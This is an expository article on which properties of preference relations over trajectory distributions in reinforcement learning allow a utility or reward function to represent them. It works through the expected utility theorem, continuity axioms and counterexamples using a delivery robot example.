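# Properties of preferences over trajectory distributions, and when a utility function can capture them

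## Trajectories, distributions and preference relations

A preference relation over trajectory distributions expresses an agent's goal by ranking those distributions. A trajectory is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions from the start of a task to its end. Most tasks involve chance, so a way of behaving leads to a probability distribution over trajectories. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from feedback, more often expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of experience. The agent then tries to maximize the expected total.

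In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the expected utility theorem, which lists the properties a ranking of uncertain outcomes must have for expected utility to reproduce it. Six properties matter for trajectory distributions. Reflexivity, transitivity and totality concern the comparisons themselves, while consistency, convexity and interpolation concern how mixing distributions probabilistically affects comparisons between them.

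Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation and the preference relation as its meaning. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that order behaviour the same way represent the same goal. Starting from the preference relation makes it possible to ask which goals no reward function can express.

### Trajectories and the distributions over them

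The definitions come from *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024). They assume a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a time horizon T. A history is the record of a task up to some point. The shortest history is a single observation, and each further step adds an action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is a history that has reached the horizon, so it holds T actions and T + 1 observations. Ω is the set of all trajectories, which is finite. With two possible observations, two possible actions and a horizon of 2, it has 2³ × 2² = 32 members. The horizon is finite because the people who rank trajectories for training can only judge a finite number of steps. In a conversation with a language model, for example, the user's messages are the observations and the model's replies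 are the actions.

An environment consists of a probability distribution over the first observation and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and action. A policy gives the probabilities of the next action for every history. Because these probabilities may depend on the whole history, the definitions don't require the Markov assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next.

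Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every trajectory. Write ρ₀ for the distribution of the first observation, ρ for the environment's rule, π for the policy and h_t for the history up to time t. The probability of the trajectory (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, o_T) is then a product with one factor for each event:

ρ₀(o₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · ρ(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · … · π(a_{T−1} | h_{T−1}) · ρ(o_T | h_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

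The same calculation can start partway through a task. D^π(h) is the distribution over trajectories when the agent is already at history h and follows π to the horizon.

A delivery robot's trajectory can end on time, late or in a collision. Policy P gives these endings probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while policy Q gives them probabilities 0.90, 0 and 0.10. P might send the robot through side streets that are clear half of the time. The robot arrives on time if they are clear, and if they are blocked it arrives late with probability 0.9 and collides with probability 0.1. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for arriving late and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a collision. Q might send the robot down a main road, which is faster but more dangerous. The route and the state of the streets are also part of the trajectory, but if the robot's designer cares only about the ending, the three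 endings can stand in for the trajectories.

### Mixtures

Given two distributions A and C and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αA + (1−α)C gives each trajectory α times its probability under A plus (1−α) times its probability under C. Sampling from the mixture means drawing a trajectory from A with probability α and from C otherwise. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the depot and follows P on heads and Q on tails, it arrives on time with probability 0.70, arrives late with probability 0.225 and collides with probability 0.075. Mixing averages the probabilities but doesn't change the trajectories, so on any given day the robot still takes one route or the other.

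A policy that picks its next action at random produces a mixture of the distributions that follow each action. A random next observation also produces a mixture, even if the policy is deterministic. For instance, P is an even mixture of a certain on-time arrival and a distribution that gives late arrival probability 0.9 and collision probability 0.1. Every D^π(h) is built from single trajectories by mixing, so a property that governs how a ranking treats mixtures also governs how it treats plans.

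### Why distributions are the things to rank

A ranking of trajectories is not enough to determine a ranking of distributions over them. Two designers may both prefer arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to a collision, but still disagree about P and Q because P is safer but less punctual. Different sets of properties will lead to different rankings of P and Q.

The other alternative is to rank policies directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) prefers distributions because some of them match no Markov policy, meaning a policy that depends only on the current state. This reason is much weaker if policies can use the whole history. A related reason still holds, because some distributions remain impossible to achieve in the environment. For example, neither route guarantees that the robot arrives on time, but a designer can still say how good a guaranteed on-time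 arrival would be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which calls a distribution over outcomes a lottery, as decision theorists do, makes a similar point in favour of expected utility theory. The designer can state what is wanted separately from the mechanics of the environment, which helps when those mechanics are complicated or unknown.

Ranking trajectory distributions instead of policies loses some distinctions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) points out that a function on policies can assign different values to two policies that differ only in states neither ever visits. Such policies induce the same distribution, so no ranking of distributions can place one above the other. For most purposes this seems a small loss, because the difference never affects what the agent does.

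### The preference relation and its first three properties

Dist(Ω) is the set of all probability distributions over trajectories. A preference relation ≼ on Dist(Ω) is a set of comparisons, where A ≼ B means that B is at least as good as A. For any two distributions A and B, exactly one of four cases holds.

| Does A ≼ B hold? | Does B ≼ A hold? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | B is strictly better: A ≺ B |
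| No | Yes | A is strictly better: B ≺ A |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference, the two are equally good: A ~ B |
| No | No | Incomparability, the relation leaves the pair unranked |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A designer who judges two distributions equally good has supplied a comparison, unlike one who cannot compare them or has not tried.

Reflexivity means that A ≼ A for every A, so each distribution is at least as good as itself. Some natural rules violate this. Suppose a designer lets A ≼ B hold only when the probability of arriving on time is at least one percentage point higher under B than under A. A distribution can't have a higher probability than itself, so A ≼ A always fails. The rule describes noticeable improvement, which is a different relation from being at least as good.

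Transitivity means that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. It rules out cycles such as A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ A, because the first two comparisons imply A ≼ C, which contradicts C ≺ A. It also rules out some patterns of indifference. Suppose the designer considers only the risk of a collision and treats two risks as equal when they differ by no more than one percentage point. Then 5% is as good as 6%, and 6% is as good as 7%, but 5% is strictly better than 7%. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but together they violate transitivity, which implies that indifference is also transitive.

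A preorder is a relation that is both reflexive and transitive. It can rank two different distributions as equally good, and it can leave two distributions unranked. For example, suppose distribution B is at least as good as distribution A exactly when B has no lower a probability of on-time arrival and no higher a probability of collision. This relation is reflexive and transitive, but it doesn't rank two distributions if one has a higher probability of on-time arrival and the other has a lower probability of collision.

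Totality rules out these gaps by requiring that for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A, which excludes the last row of the table. Economists and philosophers usually call this property completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most applications of preference logic assume it, although in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. For example, someone who has to pick one of five objects and knows which is best doesn't need to rank the other four. Totality over Dist(Ω) requires many more comparisons than ranking five objects, since even three trajectories give infinitely many distributions.

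Totality implies reflexivity. The definition covers any A and B, including the case where B is A, and "either A ≼ A or A ≼ A" means A ≼ A. A total and transitive relation is therefore a total preorder, so lists of the conditions behind the expected utility theorem often omit reflexivity. Reflexivity is a separate condition only for relations that leave some options unranked.

### Two senses of "captured by a utility function"

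The weaker sense is an ordinal representation, a function φ that assigns a real number to every distribution so that A ≼ B exactly when φ(A) ≤ φ(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so applying any strictly increasing function to φ gives another ordinal representation. Any ranking with an ordinal representation is a total preorder, because any two real numbers can be compared and ≤ is transitive.

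An expected-utility representation instead assigns a number u(ω) to each trajectory ω in Ω, such that A ≼ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is no greater than its expected value under B. The expected value under A is the sum of u(ω)A(ω) over all trajectories. For the robot, u consists of three numbers, one for each ending, while φ assigns a value to every possible combination of three probabilities.

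The second sense is stronger. Any u gives an ordinal representation φ, where φ(A) is the expected value of u under A, but a preference relation can have an ordinal representation without having such a u. Subramani and colleagues consider the goal of making a trajectory occur with at least some threshold probability, with indifference to anything above it. For the robot, this could mean that all distributions with at least a 0.5 probability of arriving on time are equally good, and all others are equally bad. Setting φ to 1 for the good distributions and 0 for the rest captures this ranking, but no u can. Two distributions in which the robot arrives on time with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, and is otherwise late, are equally good, so their expected utilities must be equal. This is possible only if arriving on time and arriving late have the same utility. But then a distribution with a 0.4 probability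 of arriving on time also has that expected utility, even though it is strictly worse under this goal.

Some total preorders have no ordinal representation at all, including some rankings that use a second criterion only to break ties. In Subramani and colleagues' hierarchy of all three cases, orderings of trajectory distributions can express more than functions on trajectory distributions, which can express more than functions on trajectories. Their proofs assume infinite trajectories and policies that depend only on the current state, so they do not automatically carry over to a finite horizon and policies with memory. The argument about the robot does not depend on either assumption.

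### The Direct Preference Process

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a Direct Preference Process as a set of observations, a set of actions, a horizon, an environment and a preference relation on Dist(Ω), which replaces the usual reward function. They designed it for learning from preferential feedback, where an agent learns its objective from comparisons, often made by people. Earlier guarantees in that field assumed that a hidden reward function generates the comparisons. Colaço Carr and colleagues regard this assumption as unrealistic and hard to verify. The process itself places no conditions on the preference relation. Properties such as reflexivity and transitivity are added as separate assumptions, so one can see what each contributes.

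Reward functions are a special case. Here a reward may depend on the whole history, which makes a reward function equivalent to an expected-utility representation. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its utility, u(ω). Conversely, setting every reward before the horizon to zero and giving a reward of u(ω) at the end turns any u into a reward function. Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, are more limited. Abel and Ho review a 2021 result by Abel and others showing that no Markov reward function can express certain ways of dividing policies into good and bad.

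The definition of an optimal policy uses only the relation. A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability, and a policy π is optimal if, from every attainable history h, its distribution is at least as good as that of any other policy π′:

D^π′(h) ≼ D^π(h)

When a reward function expresses the preference relation, this definition agrees with the standard one in reinforcement learning, where an optimal policy has the highest expected reward from every attainable history onwards.

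The definition is strict because it covers "every attainable history". Q never sends the robot into the side streets, but a blocked side street is attainable because P can lead there. To be optimal, Q would also have to specify the best continuation from that point. If two policies differ only at histories that neither reaches, they produce the same distribution over trajectories from the start of the task, but one can be optimal and the other not.

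The definition requires an optimal policy to be at least as good as every other policy, so the relation must rank it against all of them. If two policies are better than all the rest but the relation does not rank them against each other, neither is optimal, even though no policy is better than either.

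## What consistency, convexity and interpolation say

The three remaining properties, consistency, convexity and interpolation, all concern mixtures.

### The definitions

Colaço Carr and colleagues define the three properties for total preorders, although the definitions make sense for any preference relation on Dist(Ω). Each property must hold for all distributions A, B and C.

- Consistency: if A ≼ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≼ αB + (1−α)C, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
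- Convexity: A ≼ B if and only if αA + (1−α)C ≼ αB + (1−α)C, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Interpolation: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then αA + (1−α)C ~ B for some α between 0 and 1, with 0 and 1 allowed.

Consistency and convexity exclude α = 0 because both mixtures would be C, so comparing them would give no information about A and B. Interpolation includes 0 and 1 because B may be exactly as good as A or C.

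Consistency means that mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses a weak preference. For the delivery robot, policy P gives probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) of on-time delivery, late delivery and collision, and policy Q gives (0.90, 0, 0.10). Suppose the designer judges P at least as good as Q, and that one parcel in five reaches the depot so late that the robot will deliver it late under either policy. Over all parcels, P now gives (0.40, 0.56, 0.04) and Q gives (0.72, 0.20, 0.08). Consistency implies that P's new distribution is still at least as good as Q's. The choice of policy makes no difference to that fifth of the parcels, and P is at least as good for the rest.

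The threshold goal from the previous section, at least a 0.5 probability of arriving on time, violates consistency. A certain late arrival and a 0.4 probability of arriving on time are equally good, because both are below the threshold. If we mix each with a certain on-time arrival, giving the on-time arrival a weight of 0.3, the probabilities of arriving on time become 0.30 and 0.58. Only the second meets the threshold, so the two mixtures are not equally good.

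Convexity allows the reverse inference. If the designer has compared only (0.40, 0.56, 0.04) with (0.72, 0.20, 0.08), and finds the one from P at least as good, convexity implies that P is at least as good as Q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares this to a cancellation law in algebra, because the common part drops out, as when one subtracts the same number from both sides of an inequality.

Suppose the designer prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to a collision. Interpolation then requires that some gamble between arriving on time and a collision be exactly as good as a certain late arrival. If the designer puts the probability of a collision in this gamble at 0.10, the gamble is Q. Interpolation only guarantees that such a probability exists. Interpolation fails for a designer who thinks that any risk of a collision, however small, is worse than being late.

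Consistency also extends to mixtures with many parts. Suppose Aᵢ ≼ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, for a total consistent preorder, any mixture of the B's is at least as good as the mixture of the A's with the same weights. We can replace each Aᵢ with Bᵢ, one at a time. By consistency, no replacement makes the mixture worse, so by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the original.

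### The triangle of distributions

When there are three possible endings, each distribution is a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of a collision and the vertical axis shows the probability of arriving on time. The corner at (0, 0) is a guaranteed late arrival, (1, 0) is a guaranteed collision and (0, 1) is a guaranteed on-time arrival. P is at (0.05, 0.50) and Q is at (0.10, 0.90). The mixtures of two distributions form the straight segment between their points.

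Mixing A and B with C moves both points towards C. The segment between the new points is parallel to the segment from A to B, and α times as long. Convexity therefore implies that the ranking of two distributions in the triangle depends only on the direction from one to the other.

To prove this, suppose the step from A′ to B′ has the same direction as the step from A to B but is λ times as long, so B′ − A′ = λ(B − A). Rearranging gives A′ + λB = B′ + λA. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a mixture, so mixing A′ with B gives the same distribution as mixing B′ with A. Call it M, and let N be the mixture of B′ and B with the same weights. Mixing A and B with B′ gives M and N, so by convexity A ≼ B exactly when M ≼ N. Mixing A′ and B′ with B also gives M and N, so A′ ≼ B′ exactly when M ≼ N. Therefore A ≼ B exactly when A′ ≼ B′.

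Suppose that Q is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. The line from the late corner to Q rises by 0.90 while moving right by 0.10. Any other step in this direction also joins two equally good distributions, so the lines of equally good distributions are straight and parallel, with a slope of 9. Nine extra percentage points of on-time arrival make up for each extra percentage point of collision risk. At P's collision risk of 0.05, the line through Q has a height of 0.45. P is above it, at 0.50. Moving straight up replaces late arrivals with on-time ones, so P is better than Q.

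Interpolation ensures that these lines exist. The late corner ranks between the other two, so some point on the opposite edge must be exactly as good. Without interpolation, a convex relation may never rank two different distributions as equally good, and some lexicographic orders never do. With more than three trajectories, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional solid and the lines become parallel flat slices through it.

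### How convexity differs from consistency

Convexity implies consistency, which is the "only if" half of its definition, but consistency alone does not imply convexity. For a total preorder, convexity is equivalent to consistency together with the preservation of strict preference, which means that if A ≺ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≺ αB + (1−α)C.

Suppose first that convexity holds and A ≺ B. By consistency, the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A. If the mixture with A were also at least as good as the mixture with B, convexity would give B ≼ A, which contradicts A ≺ B. The mixture with B is therefore strictly better. In the lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) states that this result and the matching one for indifference follow immediately from convexity.

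For the other direction, suppose that consistency holds, mixing preserves strict preference, and αA + (1−α)C ≼ αB + (1−α)C. If A ≼ B were false, totality would give B ≺ A. The mixture with B would then be strictly worse than the mixture with A, which contradicts the last assumption. So A ≼ B.

This last argument depends on totality. Suppose a designer ranks two different distributions only when both give all three endings a positive probability, and judges all such distributions equally good. This relation is a consistent preorder with no strict preferences, so mixing cannot remove any, but it is not convex. The designer does not rank arriving on time for certain against arriving late for certain. Mixing each with P makes all three endings possible, so the designer judges the two mixtures equally good.

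### The "any chance of success" relation

A total preorder can be consistent without being convex. For example, we can count some trajectories as successes and rank distributions by φ, where φ(A) = 1 if A gives success positive probability and φ(A) = 0 otherwise. Someone who only wants to know whether a task is possible might use this ranking. If the robot succeeds only by arriving on time, a one in a million chance of doing so ranks equally with certainty.

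This relation has φ as an ordinal representation, so it is a total preorder. It has only two levels.

Consistency holds because a mixture has a chance of success exactly when at least one of its parts does. In symbols, φ(αA + (1−α)C) is the larger of φ(A) and φ(C). If φ(C) = 1, mixing either A or B with C gives a value of 1, so the two mixtures are equally good. If φ(C) = 0, the mixtures have the same values as A and B, so their ranking does not change.

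For interpolation, suppose A ≼ B and B ≼ C. There are only two levels, so B is at the same level as A or C. If B is at A's level, α = 1 gives a mixture as good as B, because the mixture is A. If B is at C's level, α = 0 gives C, which is as good as B.

Convexity fails because mixing can remove a strict preference. A certain collision is strictly worse than a certain on-time arrival. Mixing each equally with a certain on-time arrival turns the first into an even chance of a collision or an on-time arrival and leaves the second unchanged. Both results have a chance of success, so they are equally good.

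The same pair shows that there is no expected-utility representation. Any such u would have to give the even chance and the certain on-time arrival equal expected values:

½u(on time) + ½u(collision) = u(on time)

This makes u(collision) equal to u(on time), although a collision is strictly worse. In the triangle, the lower level is the bottom edge, where the probability of arriving on time is zero. The upper level is everything above that edge, so the equally good distributions fill an area instead of forming parallel lines.

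Colaço Carr and colleagues separate consistency from convexity using a relation that treats some risks as unacceptable, but that relation also violates interpolation. The "any chance of success" relation is a stronger counterexample because it satisfies interpolation. It shows that a total preorder can satisfy both consistency and interpolation and still lack an expected-utility representation.

### Three forms of continuity

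Interpolation is one of several conditions that limit how abruptly a ranking can change as probabilities change. The Archimedean axiom is another. It states that if A ≺ B ≺ C, then there are weights α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that:

αA + (1−α)C ≺ B ≺ βA + (1−β)C

This means that some mixture of A with a nonzero chance of C is still worse than B, and some mixture of C with a nonzero chance of A is still better than B.

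Israel Herstein and John Milnor used a closedness condition in their 1953 paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*. For any A, B and C, the set of weights α for which αA + (1−α)B is at least as good as C must be closed, and so must the set for which C is at least as good as αA + (1−α)B. A closed set contains its limits, so if every mixture in a sequence is at least as good as C and the weights approach a limit, the mixture with the limiting weight must also be at least as good as C.

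For a total relation, closedness implies interpolation. Denti's proof takes A ≼ B ≼ C and considers two sets of weights: those for which the mixture of A and C is at least as good as B, and those for which B is at least as good as the mixture. By totality, the two sets cover the interval from 0 to 1. Each is closed and contains an endpoint. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover an interval without overlapping, so some weight belongs to both, and at that weight the mixture is exactly as good as B.

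Interpolation and the Archimedean axiom are equivalent for a total convex preorder. The proof uses the fact that if A ≺ C, a mixture of A and C gets strictly better as C's weight increases. This follows from the result about directions, because increasing C's weight moves the mixture in the direction from A to C.

Suppose interpolation holds and A ≺ B ≺ C. Then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, and it gives weight to both, since neither alone is exactly as good as B. Giving C slightly less weight makes the mixture worse than B, and giving it slightly more makes it better than B, as the Archimedean axiom requires.

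Suppose that the Archimedean axiom holds and A ≼ B ≼ C. If B is exactly as good as A or C, interpolation is immediate. Otherwise, A ≺ B ≺ C. Let w be the least upper bound of the weights on C for which the mixture of A and C is worse than B, and let M be the mixture with weight w on C.

- If M were worse than B, the Archimedean axiom applied to M ≺ B ≺ C would give a mixture of M and C that is still worse than B. It would give C a weight above w, which is impossible.
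- If M were better than B, the axiom applied to A ≺ B ≺ M would give a mixture of A and M that is still better than B. It would give C a weight below w, but all mixtures with such weights are worse than B.

By totality, M is exactly as good as B.

The equivalence fails without convexity, even for consistent relations. For example, a designer might rank distributions in three levels, by whether success is impossible, possible but uncertain, or certain. This relation is total and consistent, and it satisfies interpolation because any true mixture of impossible and certain success is at the middle level. But it violates the Archimedean axiom, which would require some of these mixtures to be worse than the middle level and others to be better.

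The "any chance of success" relation satisfies the Archimedean axiom, but only because it has two levels, so A ≺ B ≺ C never occurs. It violates closedness, as shown by mixtures that give weight p to a guaranteed on-time arrival and the remaining weight to a guaranteed collision. For every positive p, however small, the mixture is as good as a guaranteed on-time arrival. At p = 0, it is a guaranteed collision, which is strictly worse. The set of weights at which the mixture is at least as good as a guaranteed on-time arrival therefore contains every positive number up to 1 but not its limit 0.

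*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) points out that the Archimedean property is in general weaker than closedness, even for total, transitive relations. Getting from the Archimedean property to closedness requires either a convexity condition or a further continuity condition.

### Why consistency needs closedness

Herstein and Milnor could use a very weak condition on mixtures because closedness is strong. Qin and Shubik (2015) restate their three axioms:

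1. The relation is a total preorder.
2. It satisfies closedness.
3. If A ~ B, then ½A + ½C ~ ½B + ½C for every C.

Herstein and Milnor proved that a relation satisfies these axioms exactly when it has a representation U with U(αA + (1−α)B) = αU(A) + (1−α)U(B). On a finite Ω, this is an expected-utility representation, where u(ω) is the value of U when ω is certain. Denti says they wanted a theorem that did not require a topology on the set of lotteries, meaning a prior account of which lotteries are close. Closedness only requires closeness between weights, which are ordinary numbers.

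The third axiom covers only 50–50 mixtures and only indifference. Applying it repeatedly gives the same result for quarters, eighths and all other weights whose denominator is a power of two. Extending the result to the remaining weights requires closedness. Denti warns that the theorem is much harder to prove from this axiom than from convexity.

It is easier to see what closedness contributes if one starts from consistency instead. For a total preorder, consistency and closedness together imply convexity. Suppose that A ≺ B, but mixing with C at some weight α fails to preserve the strict preference. Write A_α for αA + (1−α)C and B_α for αB + (1−α)C, so B_α ≼ A_α. Now mix again, giving weight 1/(1+α) to these distributions and the rest to A or B:

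- Mixing both A_α and B_α with B shows that B_α mixed with B is no better than A_α mixed with B.
- Mixing both with A shows that B_α mixed with A is no better than A_α mixed with A.

At these weights, A_α mixed with B is the same distribution as B_α mixed with A, so the two comparisons combine by transitivity to give B_β ≼ A_β, where β = 2α/(1+α). Each step doubles the odds of A or B against C. Starting from ½, the weights are ⅔, ⅘, 8/9 and so on, approaching 1. The strict preference therefore fails to hold at weights arbitrarily close to 1, where the mixtures are almost A and B.

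Closedness rules this out. Since A ≺ B, some mixture D of A and B is strictly between them. Otherwise every mixture would be either at least as good as B or no better than A, so two disjoint, nonempty closed sets of weights would cover the whole interval, which is impossible. By closedness again, A_β is worse than D and B_β is better than D once β is close enough to 1. This contradicts B_β ≼ A_β, so mixing preserves the strict preference.

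In the "any chance of success" relation, let A be a guaranteed collision and let B and C both be a guaranteed on-time arrival. Mixing A with C is exactly as good as mixing B with C when the weight on A or B is below 1, and B is better only when that weight is exactly 1. Consistency, interpolation and the Archimedean axiom all allow this jump.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, use a mirror image of this relation, in which certain success is best and all other distributions are equally good. They test a condition that Robert Aumann introduced in 1962, which says that if every mixture of A and B that gives A some weight is strictly better than C, then B is at least as good as C. Given convexity, this condition is equivalent to closedness. Their relation satisfies Aumann's condition and consistency but is not convex,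 so Aumann's condition and closedness are not interchangeable given consistency alone. McCarthy and colleagues also cite a 1998 result by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells that, even without totality, consistency implies convexity under a stronger closedness condition, in which the distributions on both sides of the comparison vary with α.

A one-way axiom can avoid the problem if it concerns strict preference. If a total preorder preserves strict preference under mixing and satisfies the Archimedean axiom, it has an expected utility representation. The "any chance of success" relation is not a counterexample, because mixing turns some of its strict preferences into indifference.

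### Names for the properties

In most of the literature, "independence" is a condition on mixtures and "continuity" is a condition on limits or intermediate options, but each name covers conditions of different strengths.

| Property | Other names | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Independence, in McCarthy and colleagues | Weaker than what most authors call independence |
| Convexity | Independence, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*; strong independence, in McCarthy and colleagues | "Convex preferences" in consumer theory are different |
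| Indifference survives even mixtures | Independence, in Denti's list of Herstein and Milnor's axioms | Denti also uses the name for convexity |
| Indifference survives all mixtures | Substitution | Some authors use "substitution" for convexity |
| Interpolation | Continuity, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*; solvability, in measurement theory | Equivalent to the Archimedean axiom only under further conditions |
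| Archimedean axiom | Continuity, in many textbooks | Some authors use the name for a stronger condition |
| Closedness | Continuity, in Denti; mixture-continuity | McCarthy and colleagues use "mixture continuity" for Aumann's condition too |

Solvability, a concept from mathematical psychology, means that one option can be adjusted until it exactly matches another. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, connect several forms of solvability with closedness, the Archimedean axiom and other forms of continuity.

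*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) states the stronger Archimedean condition, which requires that whenever A ≺ B, mixing a small enough amount of any third distribution into A or B leaves the strict preference in place. The "any chance of success" relation violates this condition, because mixing any amount of a guaranteed on-time arrival into a guaranteed collision makes the result as good as possible. Uyanik and Khan point out that, for total and transitive relations, independence makes their version equivalent to the usual one. Consistency is too weak to guarantee this equivalence, as the "any chance of success" relation shows.

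In consumer theory, preferences are convex if, for any option D, every mixture of two options that are at least as good as D is also at least as good as D. Every consistent preorder on Dist(Ω) has this property. If A and B are both at least as good as D, replacing A and then B by D in their mixture never improves it, and the final result is D. However, convex preferences need not be consistent. The goal of reaching a 0.5 probability of arriving on time gives inconsistent preferences that are still convex, because a mixture of two distributions that reach the threshold also reaches it.

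The mixtures in consumer theory are also usually physical. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of drinks that mix coffee, milk and sugar in different proportions, and they expect few people's preferences over these drinks to satisfy convexity in this section's sense. Someone who prefers black coffee to milk may still dislike adding more coffee to an already strong cup. This problem doesn't arise with a lottery between black coffee and milk, because the person receives only one of them.

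Convexity in the consumer sense is still useful for comparing forms of continuity. Uyanik and Khan prove that seven forms of continuity are equivalent for total preorders on Dist(Ω) that are convex in this sense. The seven include closedness, their stronger Archimedean condition, and the combination of interpolation with order density. Order density means that whenever one distribution is strictly preferred to another, a third ranks strictly between them. The "any chance of success" relation is convex in the consumer sense and satisfies interpolation, but it lacks order density because nothing ranks between its two levels.

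## The view that preferences should have every property: expected utility

On the classical view, a preference relation over distributions should have all six properties. A single number for each trajectory then determines the ranking of every distribution. The theorem behind this view is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which Colaço Carr and colleagues restate for trajectories:

A preference relation ≼ on Dist(Ω) is a total convex preorder that satisfies interpolation if and only if it has an expected-utility representation u. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent ≼ are exactly those of the form a + b·u with b > 0.

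The statement leaves out consistency because convexity implies it.

### The proof

Treat each trajectory as the distribution that makes it certain. The proof builds u in five steps.

1. **Best and worst trajectories exist.** By totality and transitivity, we can put any finite set of trajectories in order. Ω is finite, so it has a best trajectory b and a worst trajectory w. If b and w are equally good, so are all trajectories, and by consistency so are all mixtures of them. A constant u then represents the relation. From here on, suppose that w ≺ b.

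2. **Better odds of the best trajectory are better.** Let G(p) be the gamble that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. As the previous section showed, convexity implies that shifting weight to the better part of a mixture makes it strictly better, so G(q) ≺ G(p) whenever q < p.

3. **Interpolation gives each trajectory a number.** Every trajectory ω satisfies w ≼ ω ≼ b, so by interpolation G(p) ~ ω for some p. Only one p can work. If two did, transitivity would make two gambles with different odds equally good, which contradicts step 2. Let u(ω) be this p, so that u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

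4. **Substitution makes the ranking linear.** A distribution A is a mixture of trajectories with weights A(ω). Replace each ω with the equally good gamble G(u(ω)). By consistency, applied in both directions, the result is exactly as good as A. It contains only b and w, and the probability it gives b is the sum of A(ω)u(ω) over all trajectories. Call this sum U(A). It is the expected value of u under A, so A ~ G(U(A)).

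5. **The numbers reproduce the ranking.** By transitivity, A ≼ B exactly when G(U(A)) ≼ G(U(B)). By step 2, this happens exactly when U(A) ≤ U(B).

The "any chance of success" relation from the previous section fails at step 2, because under it a 10% chance of success is as good as a 90% chance. A designer who thinks that any risk of a collision is worse than being late cannot complete step 3, because no gamble between arriving on time and a collision is exactly as good as arriving late.

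*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof of the theorem. It uses similar steps, first proving lemmas on better odds and on indifference between mixtures, then the continuity result that yields the utility function.

Conversely, suppose some u represents the relation. The relation is total and transitive because ≤ on the real numbers is. The expected value of u under αA + (1−α)C is αU(A) + (1−α)U(C). Convexity follows because, when we compare this with the same mixture of B and C, the C terms cancel and we can divide by α > 0. For interpolation, suppose U(A) ≤ U(B) ≤ U(C). If U(A) = U(C), any weight works. Otherwise, giving A a weight of (U(C) − U(B)) / (U(C) − U(A)) makes the mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.

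### The delivery robot

Suppose the robot's designer judges a certain late arrival exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.8 probability of arriving on time and a 0.2 probability of a collision. Arriving on time is best and a collision is worst, so the three endings have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The two policies then score:

U(P) = 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.86

U(Q) = 0.90 × 1 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

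Q is better. The scores are also probabilities. P is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.86 probability of arriving on time and a 0.14 probability of a collision. Q is already a gamble between the same two outcomes, with a higher probability of arriving on time.

A designer who judges late arrival as good as Q, as in the previous section, has u(late) = 0.9. P then scores 0.905 and beats Q. Both designers satisfy every property, but they rank P and Q differently. The ranking switches at u(late) = 8/9, or about 0.889, because moving from P to Q adds eight percentage points of on-time arrival for each extra percentage point of collision risk. The designer with u(late) = 0.8 needs four points to accept that risk, while the designer with u(late) = 0.9 needs nine.

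One judgement about late arrival settles infinitely many comparisons. The designer can find the number through comparisons instead of naming it directly. Comparing late arrival with an even gamble shows which half of the range contains the number, and ten comparisons that each halve the range locate it within an interval less than 0.001 wide. Larger tasks need more judgements. With 32 trajectories, the designer has to find 30 numbers, one for each trajectory other than the best and worst.

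### What the numbers mean

To prove uniqueness, suppose that v also represents the relation by expected value. Since ω is exactly as good as G(u(ω)), the two must have the same expected v:

v(ω) = u(ω)v(b) + (1 − u(ω))v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))u(ω)

This is a positive affine transformation of u because v(b) > v(w). Conversely, adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which expected value is larger.

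For example, multiplying the robot's utilities by 50 and subtracting 40 gives 10 for arriving on time, 0 for arriving late and −40 for a collision. P now scores 3 and Q scores 5, so Q is still better. The choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect ratios of differences. On both scales, the difference in utility between a collision and a late arrival is four times the difference between a late arrival and an on-time one.

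Other increasing transformations can change the ranking. Taking square roots of 1, 0.8 and 0 keeps the endings in the same order but raises u(late) to about 0.894. P then scores about 0.902, more than Q's 0.90.

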